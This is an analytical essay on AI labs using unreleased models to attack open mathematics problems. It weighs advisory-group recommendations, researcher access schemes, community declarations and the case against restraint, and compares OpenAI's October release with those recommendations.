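On 23 September, OpenAI announced the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026), the group advises the company on sharing new results, on professional standards and on the use of its tools in research and learning. OpenAI calls the group independent, and the group's first recommendations support that description. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published six days after the announcement, begins by asking labs to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models, by which the group means private ones.

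A lab that complied would still have the stronger model and might still hear rumours, but it could not use that model on a researcher's problem until she could use it too. This would greatly improve the researcher's odds in the race described earlier, where she needs 30 days on average and the lab needs four. If the lab hears of her work on her first day and starts at once, she has a 12% chance of finishing first. Her chance rises to 73% if the lab has to wait five weeks, roughly how long Astra stayed private after OpenAI announced its ten results. It rises to 91% if the lab has to wait ten weeks, the time between the Navier–Stokes announcement and the release of OpenAI's next top public model.

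These figures are optimistic, because the lab could try the problem with its public model during the wait. It could also start 10,000 copies of the new model on the day of release, since the request covers private models but not compute.

The scope of the request is also unclear. Every lab tests its models on hard mathematics, and somebody would have to decide which problems count as advanced. Taken literally, the request would end projects like Ravi Vakil's, in which outside mathematicians used Google DeepMind's private systems. And because it is addressed to labs, an employee could say, as Levent Alpöge did, that he was working privately.

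AGMAI asked mathematicians what it would mean for labs to release results responsibly, and received more than 600 replies. The survey covered one situation, in which OpenAI had announced the existence of many results without giving details, so respondents were advising on results that already existed. AGMAI reports that a "clear plurality" supported its recommendations, which is more than supported any alternative but possibly fewer than half. People who answer an open survey also tend to be those who care most. The replies are reasonable evidence that mathematicians want labs to publish what they have, but weak evidence of how many want labs to stop.

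### What labs should publish

Most of AGMAI's recommendations are for labs that carry on anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result, the group wants that person to follow the usual practice of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. If nobody understands it yet, the lab should release it as soon as possible and publish:

- the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost;
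- an account of how AI came to be used on that problem;
- for a large release, how the lab chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve;
- a formal proof where possible, or a clear statement of how much the lab has formalised;
- a readable paper that cites related ideas, even those the model found independently.

The papers should go into scholarly repositories that no lab controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of later changes. AGMAI also suggests machine-readable links between the written proof and the formal one. Making these links might have exposed the mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof before publication, because someone would have had to match each written step to its counterpart in Lean.

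These rules would mainly help researchers after a race, by telling them which problems are solved and how much difficulty the model had with the others. They would not stop a lab from racing, but the lab would have to disclose how it came to try a problem. Having to admit that it acted on a rumour might deter a company that cares about its reputation among mathematicians.

OpenAI admitted hearing a rumour before its September run, but this did not settle the dispute because outsiders still don't know when each group of agents started. AGMAI's list includes the time taken but does not specifically mention the start date. A lab could post a hash of its prompts before each run, as researchers can do with their proofs, and reveal the prompts later. Anyone could then check whether work on a problem began before or after a contested email.

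Formalising a result before releasing it can delay the release. AGMAI would let a lab publish an unformalised proof, clearly marked as such, if formalisation would cause unacceptable delay. OpenAI could have released its Yang–Mills proof on those terms in September, instead of waiting more than a month for the Lean version.

AGMAI also wants labs to pay for the work of understanding their results. The amount should depend on how important and complex the results are, and existing nonprofit institutions should decide who gets the money. This would answer Terence Tao's complaint that a company which pays for the write-up also chooses who writes it.

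The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, puts more of the burden on researchers. It asks them to disclose, in a section of each paper, the tools and computing resources they used. Disclosure is good scientific practice, but it also makes the paper a stronger capability signal, since a lab learns which public model was used and how much computing the work took. The risk is mainly with partial results, because the section might show a lab how little computing the first half took.

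The signatories also want mathematical results to keep appearing in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books, with press releases and blog posts used only as supplements. Scientific American reports that editors are already receiving more AI proofs than they can vet, so journals would struggle to meet this demand.

Better citation rules may not preserve credit for long either. Bachman points out in *The Leiden Declaration* that authors don't normally cite all the older work behind the papers they cite. As AI proofs come to rely on other AI proofs, the human work behind them will appear in fewer reference lists.

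The Declaration asks less of companies than AGMAI does. It says that collaborations between mathematicians and industry should meet the standards mathematicians expect of colleagues, and that employees should be free to speak openly about corporate policies. It does not ask labs to release their models or to avoid working on open problems. The working group wrote it over the eight months after a September 2025 conference, and it reflects the technology as of May 2026, before most of the results from private models.

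### Free access to public models

On 29 July, OpenAI launched a programme that gives academic researchers free use of its released models. It planned to start with 10,000 people and reach 100,000 through 2027. Under the terms described in The New Indian Express' *OpenAI announces free ChatGPT access for academic researchers*, faculty members and postdoctoral researchers could apply for 12 months of access, with limits similar to those of the $200-a-month Pro plan. They could also invite up to four collaborators from the same institution. The offer did not include API credits, which a researcher would need to run many copies of a model at once.

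OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports more than 13,000 applications for the first round, representing up to 65,000 seats, so the company held a lottery for the 10,000 available. On 16 November it raised the target to 200,000 researchers. In *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, OpenAI promises 50,000 new grants, first come, first served. Each gives the recipient and up to two collaborators ChatGPT Plus, a lower tier than Pro.

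OpenAI and Anthropic have also each pledged $5 million to a fund at the Simons Foundation, a major supporter of mathematics, to give some researchers access to their models, according to Infobae. The combined $10 million would buy a year of a $200-a-month subscription for more than 4,000 people. The tokens that OpenAI's agents produced in September, across all the problems they tried, would cost about $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, so the fund would cover only about two-thirds of them.

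These schemes reduce differences in model access among researchers more than they reduce the difference between researchers and labs. At launch, the programme offered GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, then OpenAI's top public model, as IBTimes UK's *Experts Warn OpenAI's Free AI for 100,000 Scientists Is a Quiet Land* notes. Three days later, OpenAI published its ten results from Astra, which nobody in the programme could use yet. When participants got Astra in September, OpenAI already had the model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Giving everyone the public models would not have removed OpenAI's lead.

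Free access can still help a researcher with a head start. If she has a 14-day start on the same four-day lab and needs 30 days to finish, a good public model that halves her time raises her chance of finishing first from 45% to 69%. But she may already have been paying for that model, and her colleagues will get it free too.

A wider programme will also produce more successes with public models, and labs can get ideas for what to try next from each one that a researcher reports. In July, Altman seemed to have a different division of labour in mind when he wrote that the best approach was to "empower scientists, not to try to figure out everything ourselves", as quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI's Push Into Research Labs Explained*. Within two months, OpenAI was running its private model on every open Millennium problem.

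Equal access would not give everyone equal help, because models are much better at some problems than others. In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, tasmin argues that this creates large inequalities between research specialities, on top of those between people with and without frontier models.

### Who should control access

AGMAI warns that labs' use of internal models could create a two-tier system in which the labs outpace everyone else and alienate mathematicians from their own subject, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. At a Royal Society meeting in London in the autumn, several mathematicians objected to companies deciding who belongs in which tier.

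Martin Bridson of the Clay Mathematics Institute compared frontier models with the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. A research board there, advised by scientific committees, decides who gets access. Bridson asked why AI companies should decide who gets access to their tools, and by what criteria.

If such a board controlled time on private models, a mathematician could apply on the merits of her project instead of needing a friend at the lab. That would weaken the first premise, since some outsiders could use the strongest models before release. But she would have to describe her problem, and perhaps her approach, in the application. Reviewers in her field might be competitors, and the lab would see her work once she ran it on the lab's machines. The board would need confidentiality rules, and the lab would have to agree not to run the same problem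 itself.

CERN's member states also pay for the collider, which gives them a say in who uses it, whereas private companies own the frontier models. A government could gain a similar say by buying computing time or making access a condition of public support. Otherwise the companies would have to voluntarily give up control over who uses their models.

Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London pointed out that no institution in Romania, where she was born, could apply to use the companies' models through the new funding. She said most countries were in the same position. OpenAI describes its November expansion as worldwide. This may meet part of her objection, but only for OpenAI's own programme and its public models.

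Researchers could avoid depending on the companies by using models that anyone can download and run. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told the meeting that these do not compete with the most advanced ones. He called it an enormous problem that two American companies would control one of the main tools of mathematical research.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* proposes public computing infrastructure and research laboratories that are financially independent of industry. If Hairer is right about downloadable models, public computers alone would reduce industry labs' advantage in compute but not in models, so public laboratories would also have to train a competitive model.

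China may be trying something similar. On 11 October, eight institutions launched an alliance, led from Tsinghua University, that hopes to bring together more than 1,000 scientists working on specialised AI for mathematics. At a launch event in Beijing, the Fields medallist Shing-Tung Yau said that China was falling behind the United States in applying AI to science, according to *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express. Researchers elsewhere would benefit only if the alliance shared its models.

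Labs could also shorten the lead by releasing models sooner, though they can't eliminate it without skipping pre-release tests. But a very strong public model would cause other problems. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science warned that if a model as good as a Fields medallist cost $100 a month, "the journal economy will collapse". Researchers would then have less reason to worry about competition from OpenAI, but much more reason to worry about competition from other people using the public model.

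### Taking away the reason to race

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other Fields medallists. It appeared on 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. The medallists object to companies using open problems as a benchmark. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that somebody had found new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn them. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

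If companies accepted this, they would have less reason to race anyone. But the declaration contains no specific rule and does not mention unreleased models or unequal access. It calls only for mathematicians, companies and society to address the issues urgently. Tao regretted that the signatories had not had time for the wider consultation that preceded the Leiden Declaration.

More than 7,200 people had signed "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" by 16 September, according to M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich who was "completely dissatisfied" with it. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that nobody should have expected companies to share mathematicians' aims. Universities have themselves spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish, and he thinks the medallists missed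 a chance to push for change.

Doğan's point suggests a remedy that doesn't require any lab's consent. If hiring committees valued a good explanation of a theorem as much as the first proof, being scooped would harm a researcher less. All three premises could still be true, but she would have less reason to keep quiet. Such changes take years, though, and would come too late for a doctoral student applying for jobs this winter.

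Tao has suggested marking some problems as needing analysis as well as an answer. Stadlmann's result on prime gaps shows how this might work. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* reports that Tao was relieved Stadlmann published before the AI companies' stronger results "contaminated" the problem. If mathematicians had marked the problem this way, the companies would have earned little credit for a smaller bound without explaining what made the improvement possible and what stands in the way of a better one.

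In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Tao said that further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was now harmful to mathematics. Marking problems would be an easy way to act on that view, since the people who maintain problem lists could start at once. But a lab could still publish the bare answer, and journalists would probably still report that it had solved the problem. The marks would also show which problems experts care about. Lean can't judge an analysis, so people would have to decide whether one was good enough. And if models learn to write good explanations, a lab could also win the race to produce the analysis.

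AGMAI asks labs not to use mathematical results as marketing. Members of the Association for Human Mathematics, an American organisation with a reported membership of 752, go further and pledge not to work with commercial AI companies or publish AI-generated mathematical writing. After the October release, the association urged all mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* reports that Tao shared the statement. A boycott could make announcements less valuable to a company that needs respected mathematicians to vouch for its results. But it would need far more than 752 people, and a lab can still offer a Lean proof without anyone's endorsement.

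### The case against restraint

In the other response that Proofs and Prompts published, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, says he thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, and the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He regards machine-checked proofs as additional tools, and thinks that if AI makes celebrated problems easy, that is itself a discovery.

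This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a proof is worthless until people understand it. It is a much weaker argument for using private models, because a proof would be just as useful if it came from a model everyone could run.

The strongest objection to waiting is that the results would arrive later. The October release included a proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying the proof would be "an instant Fields Medal" for a human. If OpenAI had waited for its next top public model before trying such problems, mathematicians might have had the proof about six weeks later, which would be a small loss for a question that dates from 1859.

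But the estimate assumes that the public model would have been strong enough and that somebody would have paid for the attempt. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, and no mathematics department is likely to do the same, so many of the less famous results might have taken years. OpenAI could have tried all the problems itself once the model was public without breaking AGMAI's rule, so waiting for release need not mean giving up the results.

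Restraint would also leave the public knowing less about what private models can do. If labs stopped trying them on open problems, outsiders would lose one of the few demonstrations they can check themselves. Labs could instead test models on questions that mathematicians have answered but not published, as First Proof does. This would show whether a model can do research-level work without taking an open problem away from researchers. But experts have to spend time writing these questions, and a model that can answer all of them may still be unable to solve problems that nobody has solved.

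A ban on such runs could make matters worse if labs broke it quietly. AGMAI asks labs to stop testing and to publish results promptly, so a lab that published a new result from a private model would be admitting that it had ignored the first request. If it chose to say nothing instead, as it might, researchers would be working on solved problems without warning, as they were for 47 days on Yang–Mills.

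Nobody can currently enforce any of these rules. A journal can reject a paper, but a company that publishes on its own website doesn't need the journal. The outside evaluators who will examine OpenAI's internal models could report which open problems the company works on, but nobody seems to have proposed giving them that job. A lab that stopped working on the famous problems alone would leave them to its rivals, so each lab has a reason to wait for the others to agree.

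### What the labs have adopted

OpenAI followed AGMAI's recommendations only in part. A week after the group published them, OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts and said it had drawn on the group's advice, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Name the model and publish the prompts | neither |
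| Give the time and cost of each result | an average only, equal to three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | for ten of the 372 families of results |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | a total of about 4,000 problems tried |
| Formalise as far as possible | a Lean proof for about 42% of the main results |
| Write readable papers | very uneven |
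| Use a repository that no lab controls | OpenAI's repository on GitHub, with rules for revisions and citations |

On readability, the Information Age article describes a senior colleague of its author who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague said he would have put it "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

The Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central request, to keep advanced problems off internal models. The Guardian reported that the Institute for Advanced Study, which hosts AGMAI, also said it did not endorse the practice. But OpenAI had announced more than 100 of its solutions before AGMAI made the request, and under AGMAI's first principle, the company should release existing results as soon as possible. The October release is therefore poor evidence of whether OpenAI changed its behaviour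 after 29 September.

The results announced on 26 October don't settle this either, because the model had produced the Yang–Mills proof by 9 September. The clearest later case is at Anthropic, where Alpöge found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in mid-November with an internal version of Claude. At least one lab was thus still using a private model on the most famous open problems six weeks after AGMAI asked all labs to stop.

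The labs have been more willing to pay for access than to restrict themselves. OpenAI has doubled the target for its free programme, and the Simons fund uses an existing nonprofit as an intermediary between the companies and the researchers, as AGMAI wanted for the funding it proposed. But that money is for using the models, whereas AGMAI asked labs to pay people to understand the results. The Royal Society meeting ended without a joint statement or a date for further talks with the companies.
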